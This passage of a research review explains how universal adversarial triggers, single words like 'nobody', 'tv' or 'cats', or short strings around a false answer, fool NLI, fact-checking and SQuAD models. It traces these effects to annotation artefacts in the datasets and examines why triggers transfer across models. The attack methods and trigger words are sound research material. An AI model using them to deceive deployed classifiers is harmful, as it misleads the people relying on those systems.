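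Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried to control the meaning as well, in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*. They attacked a fact-checking model, which judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Their search jointly minimises the fact-checker's loss for the wrong label and a separate NLI model's loss for entailment. The second loss is meant to favour triggers that preserve the claim's original meaning.

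Atanasova and colleagues give GPT-2 five trigger words and a piece of evidence to generate a new claim, rather than just putting the words in front of an existing one. They keep only the claims that contain a trigger word and have the desired label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which describes the same method, reports that the fact-checker performed 23.8% worse on these claims than on the original ones. The method is less universal because each piece of evidence needs its own claim. Using an NLI model to preserve the meaning is also risky, since a single word can make such models predict wrongly.

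In a preprint of May 2026, Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the original search with 100 candidates per position, kept only words that fit common part-of-speech patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalised sequences that were improbable under GPT-2. One of the resulting triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The best trigger lowered accuracy on positive film reviews to about 4%, further than the unrestricted search had. Restricting the allowed phrases can't by itself improve the best available result, so the gain probably came from searching more widely, with a beam of five.

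Arockiaraj and colleagues tested this method only on sentiment analysis, and say it could extend to NLI. Even their sentiment result is hard to interpret as an attack, because they allowed sentiment words in the triggers, and a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" has arguably become negative.

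## What in the training data gives these words their force?

Different searches for triggers on SNLI keep returning words such as "nobody", "no" and "cats", which crowd workers used mostly when writing contradictions. The usual explanation is that models learn to associate each word with its label and apply that association even when the premise supports a different label.

### How writing habits became cues

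Workers who had to write three sentences for every caption had good reason to develop routines. Gururangan and colleagues did not watch anyone at work, but they inferred the routines from the words that resulted. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses are:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock." (entailment)
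- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." (neutral)
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." (contradiction)

A safe way to write an entailment is to make the caption less specific. "Dogs" becomes "animals", "guitar" becomes "instrument", "beach" becomes "outdoors", and exact numbers become "some" or "at least". A neutral sentence needs something plausible that the caption doesn't mention, so workers often added a purpose, a cause, or a modifier such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For a contradiction, they could deny part of the caption or replace the scene with a stock alternative. Sleeping rules out almost any activity, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that cats are common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs.

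*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured how skewed the resulting vocabulary is toward particular labels. The table lists the three most skewed words for each label and, of the training hypotheses containing each word, the percentage that have that label. It covers only words found in at least 500 SNLI or 200 MultiNLI examples.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors 78.8, sport 75.1, instrument 74.4 | several 54.7, yes 54.4, various 53.7 |
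| Neutral | vacation 91.0, winning 89.9, favorite 88.7 | addition 69.6, also 68.6, locals 65.7 |
| Contradiction | nobody 99.7, no 95.8, cats 93.4 | none 85.4, refused 80.5, never 79.0 |

Liu and colleagues counted capitalised words separately, so the SNLI figure for "nobody" applies to the word at the start of a hypothesis, which is where the attack puts it. In MultiNLI, the same word appears with the contradiction label only 77.1% of the time. In both datasets, the strongest cues for entailment are weaker than those for the other two labels.

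Short phrases can be even more strongly tied to one label than single words. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "A human" are entailments, but 99.7% of those containing "tall human" are neutral. Annotators often wrote entailments by substituting a generic noun and neutral hypotheses by adding a detail such as an adjective.

Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. About half of SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Length can't explain why triggers work, though, because "nobody" and "sad" each add one token but push the model towards different labels.

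Some of the workers' habits may have come from SNLI's instructions, which included the example about the two dogs in the field. Its entailment uses "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, and its neutral sentence adds the purpose "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they did not compare it with other instructions, so this is a plausible guess. The example also can't explain the use of negation, because its contradiction puts the pets on a couch and contains no negation.

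A habit need not be absolute to leave a mark. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe the effect with a simple model. Suppose there are two labels, and that without any habits a word would occur equally often with both. Writers discard a fraction r of the drafts in which the word appears with the label that doesn't fit their habit. For every draft that survives with the habitual label, 1 − r survive with the other, so the habitual label's share is

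1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard half of the drafts that don't fit, the share rises from 50% to 67%, and if they discard all of them, it reaches 100%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the skew in place and makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues offer this discarding process as an approximation of the outcome, not as a claim about how people actually write.

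### How much the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan and colleagues measured the combined effect of these habits with a hypothesis-only classifier, a model trained to predict the label without seeing the premise. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of single words and pairs of adjacent words. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, such a model could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

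| Test set | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis-only classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The classifier does almost as well on MultiNLI's mismatched genres, which it never saw in training, as on the matched ones. The workers' habits evidently depended little on what they were reading. Individual words also carry most of the information. A classifier that Liu and colleagues trained only on the one-sided single words scored 60.2% on SNLI.

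Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached similar figures with a recurrent network given only the hypothesis. It scored 69.00% on SNLI's test set, against 34.28% for always guessing the most common label, and 55.52% on MultiNLI's matched development set, against 35.45%. The network beat this baseline on six of the ten datasets they tested.

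The hypothesis-only model showed its largest gains relative to the baseline on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two of the ten datasets with hypotheses people wrote on request. But crowd writing can't be the only source of such cues. On SPR, which researchers generated from existing annotations using templates, the model scored 86.57% against a baseline of 65.44%, beating the best published result for any model that used the premise.

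Poliak and colleagues found no clear pattern in which datasets were vulnerable, but size seems to matter in their results. The hypothesis-only model gained on the six datasets with 25,000 or more examples but not on the four with about 10,000 or fewer. A small dataset may contain cues that a neural network can't learn from so few examples. This probably happened with SICK, where the model gained nothing even though Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier in which features such as negation were highly predictive of the labels.

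All these results describe datasets. To find out whether ordinary NLI models use the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" examples, which it did not. DA scored 84.7% on all of SNLI, 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 85.3% on the easy examples and 55.8% on the hard ones.

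Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be more difficult for reasons unrelated to wording. A model that used only the hypothesis cues would get nearly all the hard examples wrong, since they are by definition the ones on which those cues mislead. DA's accuracy of 69.4% therefore means that it uses the premise a good deal, and later models use it more. On the same hard examples, Liu and colleagues measured 72.0% for their copy of DA and 82.7% for RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019.

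### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ] = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Here p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. PMI is zero if the word doesn't help predict the label and positive if the two occur together more often than chance. Suppose 96% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The PMI is then ln(0.96 / 0.333), or about 1.06. With three equally common labels, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the 99.7% that Liu and colleagues measured gives a PMI just below it.

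The flaw in the raw measure is that a word that occurs only once gets the maximum score for the label of the hypothesis it appears in. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word–label pair before computing PMI, a step known as smoothing. The added counts far outweigh a rare word's actual counts but have little effect on a common word's score.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a significance test. For a word that occurs n times and has a given label in a share p̂ of them, they compute

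z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

which measures how far the share is from one third, relative to what chance alone would produce. They tested about 28,000 words at once and set a strict threshold to allow for this, which works out at a z of roughly 5. The table applies all three measures to invented counts.

| Word | Occurrences | Share with the label | Raw PMI | Smoothed PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
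| Rare word | 4 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
| "Nobody", as in the example above | 500 | 96% | 1.06 | 0.78 | 29.7 |
| Very common word with a slight lean | 50,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12.6 |

The significance test picks up common words that PMI nearly ignores. On SNLI it flagged a very large number of words, including "for" and "to" as signs of neutral and "there" as a sign of entailment. These regularities are real, but a word that appears with a given label 36% of the time is unlikely to flip many predictions by itself. PMI is more useful for finding possible triggers because it ranks words by how strongly they favour one label.

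A word can be rare and still be a very strong cue. Gururangan and colleagues report that "nobody" occurs in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions. Liu and colleagues' minimum of 500 examples implies a figure closer to 0.3%, but by either count the word is almost absent from the dataset. A model that treated "nobody" as proof of contradiction would rarely get an ordinary test example wrong as a result, so test accuracy would not reveal the mistake. The attack adds the word to every hypothesis, so a rule that applied to a few hundred training sentences affects the whole test set.

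### Do the triggers match the artefacts?

Wallace and colleagues checked the connection in both directions. They first ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by smoothed PMI with each label, then looked up the percentiles of thirty trigger words, ten for each label the attacker might want the model to predict. A percentile of 100 means no word has a higher PMI with that label.

| Target label | Percentiles above 95 | Lower percentiles |
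|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody 100.0, sleeping 99.99, cats 99.99, nothing 99.96, sleeps 99.88, never 99.72, aliens 99.36, alien 99.10, zombies 98.53, none 97.11 | none of the ten |
| Neutral | winning 100.0, vacation 99.99, favorite 99.98, brothers 99.94, siblings 99.89, joyously 99.78, nervous 98.45, anniversary 98.31 | underpaid 75.24, adoptive 27.23 |
| Entailment | least 99.99, near 99.95, device 99.80, objects 99.78, not 95.63 | calories 84.84, abilities 69.45, exert 60.13, environments 30.84, conspicuous 22.10 |

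The match is excellent for contradiction, good for neutral and poor for entailment. Five of the seven exceptions are words meant to produce entailment predictions, which the attack mostly failed to do. The search returns its best word even when none is effective, so "conspicuous" may be a weak trigger that reflects no artefact. Wallace and colleagues give no accuracy figures for "adoptive" either, and no percentile for "championship", one of the most damaging words they found.

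Low percentiles are hard to interpret because smoothing pushes the PMI of rare words close to zero, so one or two occurrences can move such a word far up or down the ranking. A rare word may also get its effect from words with similar meanings. The models start from GloVe vectors, which are similar for related words, and "adoptive" probably lies close to "siblings" and "brothers", both strong signs of a neutral hypothesis. If so, the model could respond to "adoptive" as it does to them, even though "adoptive" itself rarely appears in the training data. Wallace and colleagues did not test this.

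High percentiles also need careful interpretation, because they show a word's rank rather than how strongly it is associated with a label. In a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, more than a thousand have a higher PMI with entailment than "not" does.

In the reverse test, Wallace and colleagues didn't search for triggers but chose words with very high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Someone could have found these triggers by counting words in SNLI, without access to a model. "Tv" is the most informative of the three because it lowered accuracy the most and isn't a negation.

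The test lacks a control group of words with low PMI. Arbitrary words can also do damage, but Verma and Agarwal measured a loss of only 19 percentage points with random words, compared with the 86 to 88 points that DA lost. The most damaging word in Arockiaraj and colleagues' random sample, "sisters", also seems related to "siblings" and "brothers", so the same artefact may explain its effect. Singla and colleagues found their triggers by searching on hypotheses without premises, which also suggests that artefacts give these words their force.

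High PMI doesn't produce a trigger on every task. Wallace and colleagues tried the same approach on SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They surrounded a false answer with words that often occur near true ones. The best of twenty such attempts for each type of question worked only slightly better than inserting the false answer by itself. But on SNLI, counting words is nearly as effective as searching with gradients, so single words must have a large effect on the models' predictions there.

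### Does a cue in the data mean that a model relies on it?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to inferring that a model relies on artefacts because its training dataset contains them. A hypothesis-only classifier never sees the premise, so it has to rely on giveaways in the hypothesis. A model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis might still learn to do the task properly, and the hypothesis-only classifier's results can't settle whether it did.

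Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full model by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. They started from SNLI test examples that were likely to contain artefacts because either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled them correctly. One hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, so the pair is a contradiction. The edited premise has her sitting on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the pair an entailment, but any cue in the hypothesis still points to contradiction. They wrote 300 edited examples, 50 for each possible change of label. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer.

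A model that merely repeated the label suggested by the hypothesis would get all of these wrong. An ordinary RoBERTa trained on SNLI got about 73% of them right:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |

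The word-counting model, which also had access to both sentences, scored only 16%, so the new answers were not obvious from vocabulary alone. Srikanth and Rudinger write that RoBERTa was consistently above 70%, but this is true of only five of the six label changes. When a neutral pair became an entailment, RoBERTa was wrong more often than right.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with an automatic version of the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They took pairs for which a model predicted entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the prediction should change to neutral. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their prediction in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. Models trained on RTE, a small dataset in which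 the hypothesis alone reveals little about the label, did so in 97% to 100%.

Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because their method doesn't work on it. SNLI captions so often mention a man, a woman or some people that two random captions may seem to describe the same person. When the researchers checked 50 random SNLI pairings by hand, neutral was the right label for only 70%. They also warn that a model could pass the test for a bad reason, for example by predicting entailment only when the two sentences share many words.

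The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RoBERTa-base, the model that Srikanth and Rudinger used, changed its prediction in 73.4% of Elazar and colleagues' MultiNLI cases and gave the right new answer in about 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's SNLI cases. The datasets and measures differ, so the close match is partly a coincidence. But in both studies the model followed the premise most of the time and kept the answer suggested by the hypothesis in a substantial minority of cases. Srikanth and Rudinger also accept that artefacts can leave models with heuristics that an attacker can exploit.

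Both studies provide little direct evidence about triggers. They changed the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged, so most of the cues were of ordinary strength. "Nobody" appears in so few SNLI hypotheses that probably no more than one or two of Srikanth and Rudinger's examples contained it. A model may be able to override the cue from "desert" when the premise mentions the Sahara, yet be unable to override the cue from a word that had the same label in 99.7% of the training examples containing it.

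The trigger experiments are better evidence that models respond to single words than any hypothesis-only score is. Wallace and colleagues added "tv" and changed nothing else, so the word must have caused the change in DA's predictions. Their results are less conclusive about why DA is so sensitive to it. The high PMI suggests that the model learned this sensitivity from the training labels, but confirming that would require training the same model on data in which "tv" is equally common under all three labels, then repeating the attack.

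Gardner and colleagues found some evidence that the effect extends beyond extreme words. They gave ALBERT, a small transformer trained on SNLI, a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically and the 50 most weakly linked. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a RoBERTa trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

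### When is a correlation spurious?

Researchers often call these cues spurious, meaning that they help on the training data but can't be trusted elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues use a strict definition under which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label, because its contribution depends on everything around it. For example, "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review on that word alone, since it could follow a negation or be sarcastic. They call tasks that meet this standard competency problems, and SNLI falls far short of it.

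Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the definition groups words that affect the correct label with words that don't. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive opinions in a set of reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the opinion positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because changing it doesn't affect the correct label. A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in this sense, but correlation alone isn't enough.

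Removing the correlation between a word and a label doesn't stop the word from affecting the label. If reviewers used "isn't" equally often in good and bad reviews, the word alone wouldn't help a model predict the label, but inserting it in a sentence would still reverse the opinion. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features on which the label depends are more common in language tasks than features on which it doesn't.

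*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the link between negation and contradiction in NLI data as a product of crowdsourcing that doesn't hold in text written under more natural conditions. The much lower figure for "nobody" in MultiNLI shows at least that the strength of the link varies with the source of the premises. But workers' habits only partly explain the link in SNLI. Most SNLI premises describe people doing something, so a hypothesis that begins "Nobody is" will usually be false, and any worker, whatever their habits, would have found it hard to begin an entailment that way.

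Gardner and colleagues treat "nobody" as an extreme case of biased writing. By Eisenstein's standard it isn't spurious, because making "nobody" the subject of a sentence can change whether the sentence is true. The same goes for "tv" if the hypothesis says someone is watching it, although the correct label then depends entirely on the premise. Under either definition, "tv" should not shift a model's prediction in the same way whatever the premise, nor should it shift the prediction when it is placed before a complete sentence and plays no part in it.

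## Why does a word found on one model fool another?

The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found on ESIM and DA also fooled the ELMo model they had held out, and Singla and colleagues report that ESIM's triggers transfer well to DA. The main explanation is that all these models learned the same links between words and labels from SNLI. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the training data, a word such as "nobody" occurs almost entirely with one label.
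2. Using that link lowers the training loss, so any model that fits the data well will tend to learn it, whatever its design.
3. A trigger search on one model finds the words whose links affect its predictions most.
4. A second model trained on the same data has learned the same links, so the same words push it towards the same labels.

The PMI rankings show that SNLI contains links between words and labels and that the search tends to find them, but not that a second model must have learned the same links. Two networks could fit SNLI equally well while one relied more on the premise and the other more on words associated with particular labels.

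Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that we should generally expect transfer because networks trained on similar data with similar losses learn similar mappings from input to output, even if they represent the input differently inside. Suppose one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w holds the weights of its last layer. A second network stores the same vector in different coordinates, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw to compensate. Both networks give the same output for every x, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. But adding the same vector δ to each network's internal vector changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which usually differ.

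A trigger changes the input x, so ESIM and a transformer both receive the same word, even though they represent "nobody" with quite different numbers. Real models are only similar, not identical, and the proof doesn't establish how similar they must be for a trigger to transfer.

If the shared-data explanation is right, a trigger should work on most models trained on SNLI and push them all towards the same label. It should work less well on a model whose training data have a weaker link between the word and that label, or none.

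### A test on a transformer

The 2019 models tested the first prediction only narrowly because they had so much in common. ESIM and DA share GloVe vectors, and the ELMo model shares DA's design. ELECTRA-small, which Verma and Agarwal attacked in a short December 2024 preprint, shares neither word vectors nor design with ESIM. It has the same architecture as BERT and learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before they trained it on SNLI.

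They searched for triggers on ESIM alone and put them in front of about 1,000 SNLI validation hypotheses for each label. For comparison, they did the same with random words from SNLI's vocabulary. The table gives ELECTRA's accuracy in per cent.

| Gold label | No added word | Random words | Triggers from ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 71.20 | 25.78 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 83.98 | 25.76 |
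| Contradiction | 91.06 | 91.57 | 83.63 |

A stray word at the start of a sentence may disturb a model even if the word has nothing to do with what ESIM learned, so the loss from random words has to be subtracted to estimate transfer. On entailments, ELECTRA lost 64 percentage points with the triggers and 19 with random words, so the choice of word accounts for about 45. On neutral pairs, random words account for only 3 of the 61 points lost. On contradictions, random words caused no loss, so the small loss there is due to the triggers.

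The comparison is valid only because Verma and Agarwal didn't select the random words for their effect, unlike Arockiaraj and colleagues, who kept the most damaging ones.

Verma and Agarwal give "cats" and "cat" as examples of triggers for neutral pairs. Both words occur mostly in contradictions, and adding the triggers raised the share of neutral pairs that ELECTRA labelled as contradictions from 6.0% to 73.6%. ELECTRA very probably learned the link between "cats" and contradiction from SNLI, because the word doesn't negate anything. By contrast, it could have learned from ordinary English that "nobody" and "no" express negation.

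The entailment results fit this explanation less well. The published examples for this label, "nobody" and "no", both favour contradiction, and contradiction predictions rose by 39 points, but neutral predictions also rose by 25. Either the full list included words that favour neutral, or ELECTRA sometimes treats a trigger as one more detail that the premise doesn't support. Random words mostly had this second effect, with 14 of the 19 lost points going to neutral.

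Transfer to ELECTRA was also incomplete. It still labelled a quarter of the entailments correctly, whereas each of the five entailment triggers published in 2019 cut the accuracy of ESIM, DA and the ELMo model to about 1.5% or less. Verma and Agarwal don't break the results down by word or give ESIM's accuracy on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether their triggers were already weaker on ESIM or became weaker when transferred to ELECTRA.

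The random words differ from the triggers in two ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Most of the random words have weaker links to a label ("road" appears with its most common label only 40% of the time, against 96% for "nobody"), and ESIM's search did not select them. A stricter test would use words that have equally strong links but that the search did not select. The shared-data explanation predicts that these words would do about as much damage to ELECTRA as the triggers do. If they did much less, part of the triggers' effect would come from something else that ESIM and ELECTRA have in common.

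Further training on pairs with the triggers spread evenly across the labels restored ELECTRA's accuracy almost completely, as one would also expect if the links came from the data.

### Reading comprehension transfers less well

Wallace and colleagues found that triggers transferred much less well between models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose a false answer, such as "donald trump" for "who" questions or "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for up to eight words and punctuation marks to put around it. They then put the whole string in front of every paragraph, and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly the false answer.

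The search for triggers used BiDAF, a question-answering model with GloVe vectors. The triggers were then tested on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two other versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo vectors and one that also reads words character by character. The "who" trigger succeeded on 48.3% of questions with the original BiDAF, but on 21.9% with QANet, 4.2% with the ELMo version and 15.4% with the character version. The "where" trigger fell from 46.7% on the original to between 5.9% and 9.4% on the others. However, the "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo version (49.7%) than on the original (31.6%), though there were only 155 "why" questions.

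Even these figures overstate how much transferred. Wallace and colleagues also tried the false answer by itself as a baseline, like the random words in the ELECTRA test. "Donald trump" alone fooled QANet on 14.5% of "who" questions, so the words the search added contributed only about 7 points.

The next table compares four versions of the attack. The first number in each cell is the percentage success rate on BiDAF, and the second is the average over the three held-out models, calculated from their published scores.

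| What surrounds the false answer | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8 / 8.6 | 28.6 / 17.8 | 16.9 / 2.1 |
| High-PMI words, best of 20 strings | 25.5 / 17.4 | 29.1 / 21.4 | 19.9 / 15.3 |
| Words found on one BiDAF | 48.3 / 13.8 | 44.0 / 23.4 | 46.7 / 8.2 |
| Words found on two BiDAFs | 34.4 / 23.2 | 39.4 / 22.8 | 42.9 / 17.8 |

High-PMI words here are words that occur unusually often near the true answers to one type of question. On BiDAF they are far less effective than triggers found by search, and for "why" questions they never worked on any model. On SNLI, however, choosing trigger words by counting works almost as well as searching for them.

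On the held-out models, though, the high-PMI words did better on average than the words found on one BiDAF model for "who" and "where" questions, and only slightly worse for "when". The comparison is biased towards the high-PMI words, because Wallace and colleagues picked the best of twenty strings by its average success on all the models, including the held-out ones. Still, the pattern matches what the shared-data explanation would predict, which is that words reflecting the dataset have a modest effect on several models, while the search adds words that suit BiDAF in particular.

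The triggers contain both kinds of word. The "when" trigger found on two copies of BiDAF includes "since", which has one of the highest PMI values of any word before answers to "when" questions. It also includes "bani" and "evergreen", which never occur within four words after such answers. Removing any single word from a trigger made it less effective on BiDAF. But when Wallace and colleagues removed some of the words and punctuation, the success rate on the ELMo version rose from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" and from 49.7% to 72.9% for "why". This shows that some of the words were useful only against BiDAF. The higher figures don't measure transfer, because they chose what to remove by querying the ELMo version.

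SQuAD triggers also depend on more than single words. Shuffling the words that surround the false answer cut the average success rate of the "why" trigger on BiDAF from 31.6% to 1.7%, though the "who" trigger fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%. When Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its first word, BiDAF gave the false answer every time for "who", "when" and "where". BiDAF evidently picks text that resembles a name, a date or a place, and the surrounding words make the false answer look like the best candidate.

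The SQuAD and SNLI attacks differ in more than their data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the role of the data. A SQuAD trigger has several words that the search can fit to one model's quirks, while the SNLI trigger has only one word. The SQuAD attack must also produce one exact answer out of all the possible phrases in a paragraph, whereas in NLI there are only two wrong labels. A fairer comparison would test longer NLI triggers on a second model. Song and colleagues found NLI triggers of up to eight words, but tried them only on ESIM.

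### Searching on several models at once

If part of a trigger's effect is peculiar to the attacked model, searching on more than one model should help find triggers that transfer. Suppose a word's effect on model m is s + e_m, where s comes from the shared data and e_m is a quirk of that model. A search on one model tends to pick words with a large e_m, which other models may not share. Averaging the effect over two models gives s + (e_1 + e_2)/2. If the quirks are independent and have equal variance, averaging halves that variance, so the choice of word depends more on s.

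In an invented example, the search has to choose between two words:

| Word | s | e_1 | e_2 | Effect on model 1 | Average effect on both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 3.75 |

A search on model 1 chooses A, and a search that averages over models 1 and 2 chooses B. On a third model with no quirk for either word, A has an effect of 2.0 and B has an effect of 3.5. Averaging therefore finds a word that works somewhat less well on model 1 but transfers better.

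Wallace and colleagues saw this trade-off on SQuAD when they repeated the search on two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting points. The triggers' success rate on the original BiDAF fell for "who", "when" and "where" questions. On the held-out models it rose in seven of nine cases, with the largest gains for "where" on the ELMo version (from 5.9% to 30.7%) and "who" on the character version (from 15.4% to 33.5%). But for "when" questions, a 6.6-point loss on the ELMo version outweighed two smaller gains, and for "why" questions the search returned the same trigger.

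When Wallace and colleagues searched for SNLI triggers, they averaged over two models, ESIM and DA. They published no single-model search for comparison, so we can't tell how much averaging helped the triggers transfer. It can't be essential, though, because Verma and Agarwal found triggers using ESIM alone, and these still fooled ELECTRA.

Attacking several models at once doesn't always improve transfer. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and computed universal pixel patterns on one, three, five or seven of them. The number of models made no apparent difference to how well the patterns worked on the others. The patterns already worked nearly as well on those models as on the attacked ones, so averaging probably had little left to improve. But Wallace and colleagues' two copies of BiDAF also differed only in their seeds, so a shared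 design doesn't guarantee that two models have the same quirks.

### Adversarial examples as predictive features

The shared-data explanation resembles an account of adversarial images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label, so a model isn't malfunctioning when it uses them. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not a person would use or notice it.

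They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is *useful* if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is *robust* if E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, which means that it still correlates with the label after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input.

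A useful feature that fails the second condition is one that an attacker can turn against the model.

The definitions also fit a trigger word. Let y be +1 for contradiction and −1 for the other two labels, and let f indicate whether the hypothesis contains "nobody". Suppose one hypothesis in a thousand contains the word and 99.7% of those are contradictions. After scaling, f is about 31.6 when the word is present and −0.03 when it is absent. E[y · f(x)] is then about 0.04, so the feature is useful, but only slightly because the word is so rare. An attacker who can add the word to any hypothesis does the most damage by adding it to every entailment and neutral pair. The expected value then falls to about −21, so the feature is not robust.

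Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by training on images that look mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, made a tiny change that led a standard model to predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person would still see a dog, for example, in a picture now labelled "cat". If the tiny changes were meaningless noise, a new model trained on these relabelled images would learn nothing about real cats.

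CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on it in this way, with randomly chosen wrong classes, labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the features a person could see were consistently paired with the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

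Ilyas and colleagues also used a standard network, ResNet-50, to make mislabelled images of this kind, then trained five network designs on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. They conclude that attacks can transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features from the data. They also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that don't transfer and found that a classifier could learn little from them. But they concede that Nakkiran's images don't exploit predictive features at all, so their account doesn't cover every adversarial example.

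SNLI closely resembles the image case in the ways that matter for transfer. The cues predict the label on new test data, several kinds of model learn them, and the attacker changes only the input. The *HypoNLI* classifier that learned only from one-sided words roughly corresponds to the models trained on mislabelled images.

The parallel is weaker in how easily people can understand the features. Ilyas and colleagues describe the image features as incomprehensible to humans, whereas anyone can read "nobody" and guess why crowd workers used it in contradictions. This difference may be smaller than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile image features are related to meaningful ones and may be easier to interpret than the altered images suggest.

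A more serious difference is that adding a word may change the correct answer, whereas a faint change to a photograph doesn't. The feature account can explain why several models react to "nobody" in the same way, but it can't show that their reaction is a mistake.

### The missing test: a different training set

All the NLI results so far come from models trained on SNLI, so we can't use them to distinguish between what the models learned from patterns specific to SNLI and what any NLI model would learn. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of research on transfer, treats transfer across datasets as a separate problem, in which the attacked model and the target learned from different data distributions and the attack has to exploit a weakness common to both.

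The decisive test would be to train one model design on SNLI alone and again on MultiNLI alone, then add the same words to the start of the same hypotheses. If dataset artefacts explain the transfer, "never" should affect both copies, because it signals contradiction in both datasets. "Nobody" should have a weaker effect on the MultiNLI copy, because its link to contradiction is weaker in that dataset. "Cats" should affect the MultiNLI copy little more than a random word does, provided a count confirms that MultiNLI has no link between "cats" and contradiction. If "cats" still turned neutral pairs into contradictions on both copies, the MultiNLI copy could not have learned this from SNLI's captions. Many public models were trained on both datasets, so they can't be used for this test.

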